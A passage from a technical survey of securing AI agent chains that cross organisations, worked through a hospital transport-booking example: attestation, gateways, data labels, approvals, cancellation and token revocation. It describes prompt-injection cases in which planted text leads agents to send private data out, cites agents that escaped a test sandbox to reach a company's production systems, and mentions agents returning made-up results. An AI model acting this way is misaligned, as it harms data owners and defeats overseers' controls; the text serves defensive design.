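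In 2006, researchers proposed using attestation to join reference monitors on different machines into what they called a shared reference monitor, or Shamon. Jaeger, McDaniel and colleagues (2006) objected in *Shame on Trust in Distributed Systems* that most distributed systems assume every member machine is trustworthy. Penn State's project description, *CT-IS*, warns that a single component that fails to enforce its policy can, in the extreme, make authorisation ineffective. McCune, Berger and colleagues (2006) built a prototype, described in *DeuTeRiuM*, and presented it at a conference that December under the title *Shamon* (2006).

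In the prototype, each physical machine runs several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware. A thin layer of software called a hypervisor keeps them apart and controls what they share. One special virtual machine on each computer controls all traffic to other computers. Virtual machines that work on the same job carry the same label and form a coalition. A new computer joins a coalition in four stages:

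1. It obtains the coalition's policy and checks that the policy is compatible with its own.
2. The new computer and a member of the coalition attest to each other, which covers the hypervisor, the special virtual machine and the policy.
3. The virtual machine that will do the work starts and receives its label, based on an attestation of its code.
4. The two computers open an encrypted tunnel with that label, and only virtual machines whose label permits it may use the tunnel.

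The combined monitor needed only 13 authorisation checks, five of them in normal operation, while the access control system of an ordinary Linux machine handled more than 150 kinds of request. The small size matters because Anderson's panel had wanted a reference monitor to be small enough to analyse. It also makes attestation more informative, since a hash of a small program that somebody has examined is better evidence than a hash of millions of lines that nobody has. McCune and colleagues tested the prototype on two computers with a volunteer computing program and did not formally verify it. The test is evidence that the method works, but it did not involve companies with conflicting interests.

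The attestation chip records software as it loads, so later tampering may go undetected. An attacker with physical access may be able to extract the keys. Attestation can confirm the initial code and fixed data, but not data that changes. It also doesn't protect against a coalition member that runs approved software but misbehaves in a way the measurements don't capture.

### What attestation establishes about an agent

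The last two limits apply directly to language-model agents. The transport firm could attest to its agent's program, its prompt and even its model files. But the same model may choose a €180 vehicle one morning and a €340 vehicle the next, and its choice depends in large part on text that arrives after the measurement. If another company hosts the model, the measurement covers only the program that sends requests to it.

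Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this problem by attesting to the enforcement software but not the agent. Before signing a contract, both parties verify the build that the Airlock is running, so they need not rely on whoever hosts it. The guarantee does not require the agent to be well behaved, and the parties never have to measure it. They still have to trust the Airlock's open-source software, its small proof checker, and the descriptions of what each tool does.

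InterSAGE gives each agent an Agent Identity Card with separate signatures for the developer, the code package, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs, so an attacker who took over the transport firm's deployment could not pass off a different code package as the developer's. The agents also attest to each other before they work together. Zou and colleagues criticise systems that rely on policy checks at run time or on attesting to an agent's behaviour, because a misconfigured policy or a compromised attestor can silently widen what an agent may do. They instead write the upper limit of an agent's capabilities into its signed credential. This guards well against later mistakes in the rules, but the limit applies only where a service asks for the credential.

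The hospital would therefore get answers to some of its questions about the firm's gateway:

| The hospital's question | Can attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which gateway software started on the machine? | Yes, if the hospital knows the expected value |
| Which policy file did it load? | Yes, if the measurement includes the file |
| Does the file express the €200 limit correctly? | No, a person has to read it |
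| Is the software unaltered an hour later? | No, if the chip records software only as it loads |
| Will the model choose a suitable vehicle? | No |
| Do all of the agent's actions pass through this machine? | No, because the agent may have credentials elsewhere |

The policy file is harder to interpret across companies because they may use the same word for different things. In the 2006 prototype, a label such as "green" on one machine could correspond to "blue" on another, and a fixed mapping translated between them. The hospital and the firm would need a similar mapping for the €200 limit. Otherwise, both files could have valid hashes and still allow two debits of €170.

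### The assumption of a single gateway

The last question in the table is also the weak point of the mathematical guarantees. In the Agentic Principal Chain, the damage an agent can do never grows from one hop to the next. Muruaga proves this for a system in which every tool call passes through one gateway, "the single chokepoint for action execution". A model cannot get past the gateway by producing different text, because text that is not an approved call never reaches a tool.

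The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway, the identity provider, the software that makes policy decisions, the signed policy files, the approval service or the store of records. One company can reasonably try to protect all of these, but the hospital, the transport firm and the payment provider do not share a single set of them.

The theorem describes the resources that the gateway will let agent *i* reach, which the previous section called BR(i). An agent with credentials that work without the gateway can do more:

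```
actual(i) = BR(i) ∪ standing(i)
```

If standing(i) is empty for every agent, the theorem describes everything the agents can do to the protected resources. If the payment provider's agent keeps its debit right, the proof is still correct, but what the agent can actually do grows at the last hop while BR(i) shrinks. To know whether it can use the theorem, the hospital would have to obtain a list of credentials from each company in the chain.

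The strength of the guarantee depends on which domain lacks a gateway. Suppose the transport firm has none, but the payment system requires a token that the hospital signed. The €180 cap still holds, because the firm's agent can only narrow the token. But the hospital loses control of everything else the firm's agent does, including whom it tells about the patient. If the payment provider has no effective check either, the cap is lost too, and only the €5,000 limit the hospital originally granted protects it from a large debit.

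The rules against forbidden combinations are weakened more, because they depend on a complete history. Suppose the booking agent reads a patient's record through the hospital's gateway, and the firm's agent later sends a message without going through a gateway. Neither company has a record of both actions, so neither can refuse the message. Even if the firm had its own gateway, the two gateways would have to share their histories. A similar gap appeared in Muruaga's own tests, where the system blocked 23 of 24 attack variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome. The one that got through read data in one session and sent it in another, and each session has its own history.

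The two gateways would also need to agree on an order of events, because the theorem about combinations assumes that the gateway checks actions one at a time. Otherwise, the hospital's gateway and the firm's gateway could each approve half of a forbidden pair in the same second, and each decision would be correct given the history that gateway had. Both systems would have to assign each resource the same damage value too, which is unlikely if the companies rate their own risks.

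Even within one domain, a gateway's effectiveness depends partly on the network around it. AGNTCY cites a recent OpenAI security evaluation in which agents found an unknown flaw and escaped from their sandbox. They reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for anything that would help them solve a benchmark. This happened in a test, not a production deployment. Even a perfect gateway policy would have had no effect on connections that never reached the gateway.

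### The options, including a contract alone

The hospital can configure only its own machines, so every option that relies on another company's systems begins with that company agreeing to install something. The hospital could also rely on an agreement alone. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that legal contracts work because a party that breaks one may have to pay compensation. An AI agent is not generally a legal person, but the companies behind it may be liable for what it does. If the transport firm had agreed to a €200 limit and its agent caused a €340 debit, the hospital could claim back €140.

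That arrangement is reasonable for losses that are small, easy to notice and easy to reverse, and it costs far less than new software at three companies. It works poorly for a disclosed diagnosis, because compensation does not make the information private again. For the hospital's money, the best place for a technical check is the payment system, where one change covers every agent that might request a debit.

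| Option | Whom or what the hospital has to trust | What happens to the €340 debit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final service demands a narrowed token | The payment system | Refused | The service also accepts a standing credential, or the token has no cap |
| The transport firm's gateway applies its policy | The firm, its rules and its staff | Refused only if the firm has entered the €200 limit | The rule is missing, or the agent can go around the gateway |
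| The firm's agent calls back through the hospital's gateway | Its own gateway, and the provider to ignore other requests | Refused | The provider still accepts the firm's requests, or the gateway is down |
| A shared gateway or ledger decides | Its operator or participants, and the payment system | Refused if the payment system waits for the decision | The payment system doesn't consult it |
| The firm's gateway proves its software by attestation | The chip's maker, the approved software and the policy file | Refused if the file contains the limit | Someone tampers with the software later, or the agent acts from another machine |
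| A contract with no technical check | The firm, and a court if necessary | Paid, with €140 to reclaim | Nobody notices, or money cannot repair the harm |

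## Data rules that travel with the task

The €200 cap limits how much the agents may spend, but not whom they may tell about the patient. Even if the payment system refused every debit over the cap, the transport firm's agent could still pass a diagnosis to a driver or to another company's agent. The hospital needs a separate limit on where its data may go.

Ordinary access control doesn't provide data rules that travel with the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes access control as a gate that only decides whether an agent may have a resource. The booking agent needs the home address in the patient's record, so the gate lets it open the record, but the gate can't then control where the contents go. A rule that forbids sending any message after reading a record would protect the diagnosis, but it would also stop every booking.

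A data limit can also get lost between systems. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service would deliver any text to anyone.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached as programs use the data, and checks the label before the data leaves the system. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which limit who may receive the data, from integrity labels, which record how far the data can be trusted, so that unreliable text cannot steer an action that needs reliable input.

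A confidentiality label can be a simple list of permitted recipients. For the wheelchair journey, the hospital might choose these:

| Data | Who may receive it |
|---|---|
| Pick-up time, 11:30 | Hospital, transport firm, payment provider |
| Home address, 12 Mill Lane | Hospital, transport firm |
| Need for a wheelchair | Hospital, transport firm |
| Diagnosis | Hospital |

When an agent merges data, the result may go only to parties that could receive every part of it:

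```
recipients(x merged with y) = recipients(x) ∩ recipients(y)
```

The booking message contains the first three items, so it may go to the transport firm but not to the payment provider. If the model added the diagnosis, only the hospital would be allowed to receive the message, so the gateway would refuse to send it. The rule for integrity labels is just as cautious, and a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted.

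The formula uses only the labels, not the meaning of the data. Suppose the north entrance serves mainly the kidney unit, and the same patient leaves by it at 11:30 three times a week. A dispatcher could guess that the patient is on dialysis, although every item in the message was allowed to go to the firm. The merged label is only as strict as the strictest label on any item, but the items together reveal more than any one of them. Somebody at the hospital would have to notice the pattern and either write a stricter label for the combination or have the vehicle wait at another door.

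*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes checking outgoing text. Software lists the protected records an agent has touched, and a separate language model compares those records with the text before it is sent. According to the paper, this can catch paraphrases and coded references that pattern matching misses. The check might well catch a message that hints at the diagnosis. It would be less likely to catch the dialysis pattern, which appears only across several weeks of messages. The language model can also misjudge a text.

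### Label creep

Conventional software can copy a label along with a field, but a language model reads the whole record and writes new text, and nobody can say precisely which words depend on which input. FIDES, a research system that *SPA* describes, therefore combines the labels of everything its planning model has seen and checks each tool call against the combined labels. If the hospital did this, a booking agent that had read the diagnosis could send nothing to the transport firm, not even the pick-up time. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and tracking them is useless.

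*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the arrangement of agents can reduce this effect, which it calls label creep. The simulation, which used no language model, generated random tasks of 20 linked tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many calls ended up with the sensitive label. Labels spread further when messages passed through intermediaries. With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing every message through one orchestrator raised the share of labelled calls by about five percentage points, compared with an ideal network of direct links.

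Adding agents reduced the share because each agent's memory kept some data separate, but it could greatly increase the number of links to monitor. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped in every arrangement. The hospital could apply this by having a separate records agent read the file and tell the booking agent only whether the patient needs a wheelchair.

That one-word answer still comes from the medical record, so under a strict rule it keeps the record's label. Someone has to authorise its release, a step security engineers call declassification. The hospital could write a fixed rule that lets the records agent release only this answer to approved transport firms. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent label creep and that systems also need a safe way to declassify data.

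### Labels at another company

The transport firm's systems don't have the hospital's labels unless the hospital sends them with the data. The simplest way to send them is a sticky policy, a rule attached to the data it governs. The hospital's message could include the rule that the firm may use the address for this journey only, may give it to the driver, and must delete it after a week. In a stronger version, the hospital encrypts the address, and a key service releases the key only to a recipient that accepts the rule. Once the firm's agent has decrypted the address, though, its software can ignore the rule.

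In distributed information-flow control, the receiving machine enforces the label. DStar, a research system from 2008, runs a small program called an exporter on each machine to handle labelled traffic to other machines. A label consists of categories, such as patient data, and the machine that creates a category can sign certificates authorizing other machines to handle data in that category. The hospital's exporter would send the address only to a machine with the right certificate. The operating system there would then apply the label to any program that read the address, so the firm's agent could pass it to the dispatch system but not to an uncertified machine. DStar needs no central authority, which would suit companies that don't want to appoint one.

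Both approaches depend on the receiver honouring the rule. A DStar certificate records the hospital's decision to trust the firm's machine, but an altered exporter could drop the label. Attestation could give the hospital some evidence about the software, but it would not show whether a dispatcher reads the address aloud. The hospital has the most control before it sends the message, because it cannot recall data that a partner has received.

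A2A messages can carry labels in their free-form metadata, but an agent that doesn't recognise the convention would ignore them. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) gives an example in which one agent passes an untrusted instruction to another. When the instruction travelled over a channel that the defence monitored, its label arrived with it, and the defence blocked the second agent's critical call. The defence could not help when the first agent paraphrased the instruction over an unmonitored channel. A delegation chain across companies is likely to have several unmonitored channels.

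Following data between agents is hard even with full access to them. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes 30 test scenarios in which data moved between sessions or between agents. The paper's own tracker, NeuroTaint, found 28 of these flows and FIDES found five. FIDES also reported a flow in 94 of 140 control scenarios that had none, while NeuroTaint did so in one.

### Holding a message until somebody has checked it

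A gateway that must decide immediately can only allow or refuse, and the evidence that a message is harmful may appear later. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, describe a monitor that can also hold an action. Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine, and the agent's requests to the network and changes to its working files have to pass through the monitor. The operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the parties cleared to receive them. Kairos then handles each action in one of three ways:

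- It refuses the action if a rule forbids it.
- It releases the action if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the data are cleared for that recipient.
- It holds anything else.

During a hold, the agent can continue with a stand-in reply while Kairos keeps the agent's file changes in a separate copy. Before anything becomes irreversible, a decision-maker releases or refuses the held actions. The decision-maker was a language model in the tests but could be a person, and it cannot overturn a refusal by the policy. A stand-in reply works for a request that only reports success, but the booking agent needs the firm's real answer, so somebody would have to decide before the message went out.

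Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, which Muruaga also used, with 97 ordinary tasks, 629 attack cases and GPT-4.1 as the agent. Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. The holds account for much of the task completion. A version that refused everything Kairos would have held stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

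Holds reduce utility more on open-ended tasks. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, Kairos allowed 1.7% of attacks, compared with a published 37.8% for an undefended agent, but completion of the user's tasks under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one hold kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. An attacker that repeatedly rewrote its text to get past the defence succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The attacks that still worked exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the decision-maker treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

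Hempel and colleagues tested one agent with simulated tools, connected through an adapter, so the attack results do not cover the virtual machine. Kairos recognises sensitive data by matching words from files the agent has read. If the record gave the diagnosis as "end-stage renal disease" and the agent wrote "kidney patient", the match would probably fail and the message could go out. Because the policy sets sensitivity by location, a hospital that kept addresses and diagnoses in the same file would have to treat both as equally sensitive.

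*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks data across several agents. It copies the data's labels to every hand-over, message and summary, and holds irreversible actions until it has checked the whole workflow. It releases a held message only if the task needs it and the recipient is authorised. Across four benchmarks, successful attacks fell from 69.3% to 12.7%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 95.0% to 90.6%.

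When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels pass between agents, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 12.7% to 22.8%. This is a rough approximation of a partner that honours only some of the hospital's labels. SafeFlow reconstructed the harmful path in 63.5% of cases when its check had only local evidence, compared with 89.2% when it had all the upstream evidence. All the agents ran in one shared runtime that exposed their plans, messages and tool calls. Opaque execution would hide most of that material between the hospital and the transport firm.

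### Results that come back

The hospital also receives text from the firm's agent, including questions, status messages and the final artifact. Lotfi and colleagues point out that an agent can advertise a skill it lacks and return a made-up result without A2A detecting it. The text can also contain malicious instructions, even if the transport agent is honest, because the agent might read a supplier's web page with a planted instruction and repeat it in its summary. Lotfi and colleagues cite research in which a malicious instruction copied itself from agent to agent, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

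*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how such text gains authority as it passes between agents. The paper starts with CaMeL, a defence for single agents in which one language model writes a program from the user's request without seeing any outside data, and another processes the data but has no tools. In a test with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, the orchestrator put data from a database agent into its written request to a notification agent. The notification agent took the whole request as its user's instruction, including text that an attacker had planted in the database, and sent private data to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

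Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output. It never reads the data, which arrive with a record of their origin. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no defence, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. In every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents, data had turned into an instruction on the way to another agent.

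CaMeL itself causes most of the drop in completed tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the second channel lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Agents failed mostly because they had to commit to a plan before seeing the data and could not add a step when a result called for one.

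The design assumes a tree of agents under one interpreter, which can verify where each value came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave direct exchanges between peer agents for later work. In such an exchange, the hospital would have to trust the firm's account of where its data came from. The hospital's gateway should therefore label everything from the firm as untrusted on arrival, before the booking agent's model reads it, because afterwards nobody can separate the firm's influence from the rest of the model's text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) shows a way to keep the label in place. A sub-agent's result comes back in a labelled wrapper that the outer agent can pass on unopened, and the outer agent's own label changes only if it looks inside.

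A reply labeled untrusted can still be useful. Zhou and Zhang separate evidence from authority: a directory may show which address belongs to an approved recipient, but a retrieved document cannot add a new recipient. Similarly, the firm's artifact can supply a price and a pick-up time, but a sentence in it that asks for the patient's record does not permit the booking agent to send the record. Restricting the firm to a yes or no would not solve this, because a "yes" can still release confidential data if the hospital's program treats it as approval.

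Labels also do not show whether a result is correct. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent that could not find data for the requested period or machine returned data for a similar one. The parent agent's fixed program might then continue with that data. The booking agent could likewise accept a vehicle for 12:30 as if it were the 11:30 one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed proof of origin might justify a less restrictive label. The rules could then allow only a signed reply from the transport firm to set the fare, up to the cap.

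### Sending less

The hospital has less data to protect if it sends less. AgentSandbox, Zhang and colleagues' design with a fresh agent for each task, includes a data minimiser that gives the agent only the personal data the task needs. The system may ask the user for a justification before it releases more. A firewall then forces messages into a fixed structure. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the average share of successful attacks fell from 44.4% to 4.3%, while completion of ordinary tasks barely changed. The tests covered the whole design, so the results do not separate the effect of minimisation on task completion from that of the fixed structure.

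The four systems used different models and attacks, so the figures below are not a ranking. None of the tests involved two organisations.

| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it | Where the test ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% | One agent with simulated tools |
| SafeFlow | 69.3%, 12.7% | 95.0%, 90.6% | Several agents in one runtime |
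| multi-CaMeL | 12.9%, 0.0% | 24.8 points lower with it, on AssetOpsBench | Several agents under one interpreter |
| AgentSandbox | 44.4%, 4.3% | 83.8%, 82.0% | One user's agent system with simulated tools |

How much an agent has to disclose also depends on its plan. Zhou and Zhang recommend comparing plans that would do the job equally well and choosing one that needs less access and disclosure. If the booking agent asks three firms for a price and gives each the patient's address, two firms learn it unnecessarily. The agent could instead request quotes using only the distance, approximate time and type of vehicle, then give the address to the firm it chooses. This requires an extra exchange of messages, and the quote may be less accurate.

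For the booking itself, the two companies could agree on fixed fields in place of free text:

```json
{
  "trip": "7041",
  "vehicle": "wheelchair",
  "pickup": "north entrance",
  "destination": "12 Mill Lane",
  "time": "11:30",
  "maxFare": 200
}
```

The hospital's gateway can check each field against its label and refuse any field it doesn't recognise. It should also restrict the values, for example by limiting the pick-up field to a list of entrances, because a model could otherwise write the diagnosis there. The firm's agent gets a trip number instead of a name. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) describes a similar approach called CapChain, which uses tokens to limit which fields of shared data each agent may access and forward.

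Fixed fields are less flexible than free text, and the form above has no field for an oxygen bottle or an accompanying relative. The companies can add fields for common needs, but a general notes field would bring back the original problem. Leaving out too much can also harm the patient, since a driver may need to know that a passenger must not travel alone. If the form has no field for that, somebody on the ward will probably phone the firm, and the gateway cannot control what they disclose.

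## Approval, cancellation and records along the chain

Sometimes the hospital will want to pay €340, for example when only one wheelchair vehicle is free and the patient has to leave that morning. The agents can't raise the €200 cap, because a narrowed token only lets each of them lower it. The request has to go back to a person with more authority, such as the nurse, who may approve transport up to €1,000.

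### How a request climbs to a person

A2A has a task state for this, called authorization-required. An agent puts a task into it when the next step needs a credential that the agent lacks or a person's approval. Suppose the transport firm's agent has reserved the vehicle and wants the money before it sends a driver:

1. The payment provider's agent tries to debit €340, and the payment system refuses because the hospital's token allows only €200.
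2. The provider's agent pauses the payment task and states what it needs.
3. The firm's agent has no authority over the hospital's cap, so it pauses the journey task and sends the request on.
4. The booking agent shows the request to the nurse. If another agent had given the booking agent its work over A2A, the booking agent would pause that task too.
5. The nurse approves, and the hospital's authorization server issues a new token for one debit of up to €340.
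6. The provider's agent presents the new token, and the payment system checks it and pays.
7. The provider's agent completes the payment task. The firm's agent then sends the driver and completes the journey task.

After the second step, the payment task could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "payment-task-83",
  "contextId": "journey-7041",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
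    "message": {
      "messageId": "msg-7102",
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "A debit of €340 for journey 7041 exceeds the €200 limit and needs approval." }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The state is a fixed value, so the hospital's gateway can recognise a pause in any reply and send it to a person, even if the booking agent's model would have tried to answer it itself. The amount and the reason appear only in the text, which the firm's agent may reword before passing the request on.

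Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises sending the new credential out of band, over a channel that the requesting agent controls. If the hospital put the token in its reply to the firm's agent, every agent on the way to the provider could read it. The provider's agent could instead give an address where the hospital's server can deliver the token. That address also travels through the firm's agent, which could replace it. The hospital should therefore check that the address belongs to the provider and tie the token to the provider's key.

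Red Hat (2025) described an earlier practice in which the client obtains secondary credentials separately but passes them in the body of its request. MuleSoft documents a gateway policy that still works this way. If the second token is missing, the gateway returns an authorization-required task with the original task and context ids, then looks for the token in the body of the next message. Sending the token in the message body is acceptable when the gateway's owner is the intended recipient, but not when the token has to pass through another company's agent.

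### What the nurse's answer permits

The pause gives the provider's agent no permission. According to AGNTCY, the working draft of the A2A specification forbids agents to treat the change of state alone as authorisation for any operation. This matters because a reply can restart a paused task. Corti's documentation for its A2A agents, for example, has the client send a new message to resume a task that was waiting for input. If the provider's agent treated any such message as consent, the transport firm's agent could approve the debit by answering "go ahead".

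The draft assigns the open questions about the answer, including its scope, validity and revocation, to the agent's implementation, the issuer of the credential, or an A2A extension. If the nurse simply clicked "approve", it would be unclear whether she had also approved:

- a second debit of €340 after a failed first attempt
- €30 for waiting time
- the same fare for next week's return trip, which may share the context id
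- a debit made after her shift had ended

The rule that a credential from one pause does not automatically cover later messages helps with some of these questions. The companies still have to settle the others themselves, for example by using the task-bound authorisation object that AGNTCY has sketched and adding a field for the amount.

The nurse also has to understand what she is approving. AGNTCY argues that she needs to see both the objective she delegated and the specific action an agent now wants to take, because neither is enough on its own. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that an approval screen may show one agent's intention and hide what the agents behind it will do. For example, "Confirm transport for journey 7041" would hide the €340 debit. They also warn that reviewers may stop reading when too many requests arrive,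 and that an agent may execute a request automatically when nobody answers in time. They recommend that unanswered requests fail. A language model generated their list of threats and experts then reviewed it, so the list shows what might go wrong but not how often.

AGNTCY's approval feature for tool calls works within one hop and waits only a short time, whereas an A2A pause can last much longer and travel through several agents. AGNTCY proposes to let its policy rule trigger the A2A pause, but nobody has yet built the software to connect the two.

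### Answering with a verifiable credential

The provider might want proof that the person who approved the fare was allowed to. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about its holder, such as "this person may approve patient transport up to €1,000 for the hospital". Anyone who trusts the issuer can check the signature without contacting the issuer.

DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes an extension that uses these credentials to answer an authorization-required task. It relies on OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, an existing protocol for requesting and presenting credentials. The provider's agent declares the extension on its Agent Card. When it pauses the payment task, it adds an `authorizationRequest` object to the metadata of its status message, containing the details the client needs to start the exchange. The credential may be in a wallet that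 the booking agent controls or in the nurse's phone wallet, in which case the agent forwards the request to her. The holder signs a presentation of the credential, and the provider's agent checks the signatures and the required claims before it continues.

The extension suits the hospital because the nurse doesn't need an account with the provider. The presentation also includes a one-time number from the request, so nobody can reuse the presentation for another request. DSR Corporation, which developed the extension, says this creates an audit trail of which credential was presented for which task.

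But a credential about the nurse's role shows only that she may approve such fares. The companies also need evidence that she approved this €340, so the request she answers has to include the amount and the account, and the wallet should show her both. Approval from a wallet the agent controls is weaker evidence, because a misled model could present the credential without asking anyone.

The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) describes the extension as experimental and its specification as a first draft that may undergo breaking changes. The project created the repository in May 2026. DSR Corporation points to two open-source implementations and says the extension must still mature and be approved by a vote of A2A's technical steering committee to become official.

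### Cancelling a task that another agent has handed on

Suppose the patient's daughter arrives with a suitable car, and the nurse cancels the journey. The booking agent sends a `CancelTask` request to the transport firm's agent. Google Cloud lists the request's fields as the task id, the optional routing string and free-form metadata. None of them refers to the payment task, and the hospital may not know that task's id. Even if it did, it probably couldn't cancel the payment, because A2A requires the provider's agent to check whether a caller may access a task, and the provider's client is the transport firm.

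The firm's agent therefore has to send its own cancellation to the provider's agent, and developers have to build this relay. *How to propagate cancellation across multi-level LangGraph agents*, a question on a developer forum, asks how a user's click on "cancel" can reach the last of three separately deployed agents. One team owns those agents and can at least change all three programs.

A cancellation request may also arrive too late. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, a manual page for a command-line tool, calls cancellation cooperative and notes that the agent may already have finished. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling tasks in one of its products, adds the condition "if supported" and tells clients to expect no more updates afterwards. The firm's agent might therefore mark the journey as cancelled after the provider has taken the €340, and the booking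 agent would receive no later update about the money. According to the A2A Project, nobody can restart a cancelled task, so the hospital would have to request the refund in a new task.

Cancellation would work better if it reported what had already happened. The firm's agent could cancel the payment task, wait for the result, and only then return the state of the journey with a list of completed actions. Both companies would have to agree on the list's format, since A2A does not require one. Zhou and Zhang also note that when work is delayed, a delegated agent may continue after the agent above it has changed its plan, and a retry may repeat an action whose first outcome is unknown. For example, if a network fault blocked the provider's reply, the firm's agent might request a second debit after the first had succeeded.

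### Token lifetimes and withdrawn authority

Cancelling a task does not invalidate its tokens, and even a revoked token keeps working until it expires unless the payment system checks with the issuer that it is still valid.

The delay can add up along the chain. Suppose each token lasts one minute, and each exchange returns a new token with a full minute:

| Token | Issued at | Expires at |
|---|---|---|
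| Booking agent to transport firm | 11:00:00 | 11:01:00 |
| Transport firm to payment provider | 11:00:59 | 11:01:59 |
| Provider's agent to payment system | 11:01:58 | 11:02:58 |

The last token could permit a debit almost three minutes after the hospital issued the first token, even if the hospital withdrew the first token at 11:00:10. With *n* tokens of lifetime *L*, the delay can approach *n* × *L*. If no token may expire later than the one it came from, all of them expire by 11:01:00.

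A short-lived token may expire before the nurse approves the payment, because she may need ten minutes to answer. The hospital should issue the €340 token after she approves, and check then that the patient still needs the journey. The payment system could also ask the hospital whether a token is still valid before each large debit. Withdrawing a token would then take effect almost immediately, but those debits would stop whenever the hospital's service is down.

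Withdrawing an agent's authority is more complicated when several agents delegate to it. Suppose the payment provider's agent also works for a hospital accounts agent that pays monthly invoices. The hospital wants to stop the transport firm's payments but keep paying the invoices.

VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang summarise, treats delegation as a graph, in which agents are the points and each hand-over of authority is a link, or edge. Revoking an edge withdraws that particular delegation. An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of valid authorisation leads to it:

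| Edge that the hospital revokes | Transport firm's agent | Payment provider's agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Authorised | Authorised through both paths |
| Booking agent to transport firm | Not authorised | Authorised through the accounts agent |
| Accounts agent to payment provider | Authorised | Authorised through the transport firm |
| Both | Not authorised | Not authorised |

In the second row, the provider's agent must not use the accounts agent's authority to finish the cancelled journey's payment. The payment system should therefore check which path a request came through and whether the agent still has any valid path. Otherwise, the provider's agent could become a confused deputy again.

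Zhou and Zhang note that systems of this kind depend on coordinated state and revocation rules. In the hospital's chain, each company knows only its own links, so someone would have to combine that knowledge or pass each revocation on. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft as of July 2026, proposes a protocol that includes revocation propagation and federation between organisations.

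### Whether stop controls take effect in time

A pause or cancellation helps only if the software stops. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in six open-source frameworks with small programs that needed no language model. Each program recorded when an action took effect relative to a pause, cancellation or timeout.

| Failure | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI | LangGraph.js |
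|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another action runs while an approval is pending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No approval before actions | Yes |
| An action from before the pause runs again after approval | Yes | No | No | No | No result | Yes |
| An action takes effect after cancellation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An action takes effect after a reported timeout | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, but the timeout is reported late | Yes |

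The cancellation failures in the five Python frameworks involved tools running on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. Purely asynchronous tools stopped correctly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them, but not in LangGraph.js. The OpenAI framework would not attach its own time limit to a tool it could not stop.

The approval failure occurs when an agent starts several actions in the same step. If the booking agent proposes a €340 debit and a message to the driver together, the approval pauses the debit but not the message. By the time the nurse rejects the journey, the driver already has the patient's address. Khan ran 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 actions in the same step as the approval ran during the pause. None of the 331 independent actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the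 same path. A developer can therefore avoid the problem by making every sensitive action depend on the approval.

Whether this is a bug depends on what the control is supposed to do. Khan calls it a mismatch with what operators expect, and cites LangGraph's documentation, which describes pausing "graph execution", not just one branch. Letting unrelated actions continue is often useful, but operators need to know that those actions will continue.

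On ten tasks written for the test, GPT-4o proposed the risky combination in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. In live tests, actions ran during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, including every run in which a model proposed the combination. On more natural customer service tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear. Khan, an independent researcher whose work is a preprint, does not estimate how often the problem occurs in working deployments, and newer models may behave differently.

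Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a gate outside the framework that holds each action until someone approves or rejects it, cancels rejected actions, and blocks repeats and any late actions after a cancellation. It stopped every failure in the tests, provided that every action went through it, and added about one millisecond per write. Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that work can resume after a crash, prevented repeated actions after a restart but still let other actions run during a pause.

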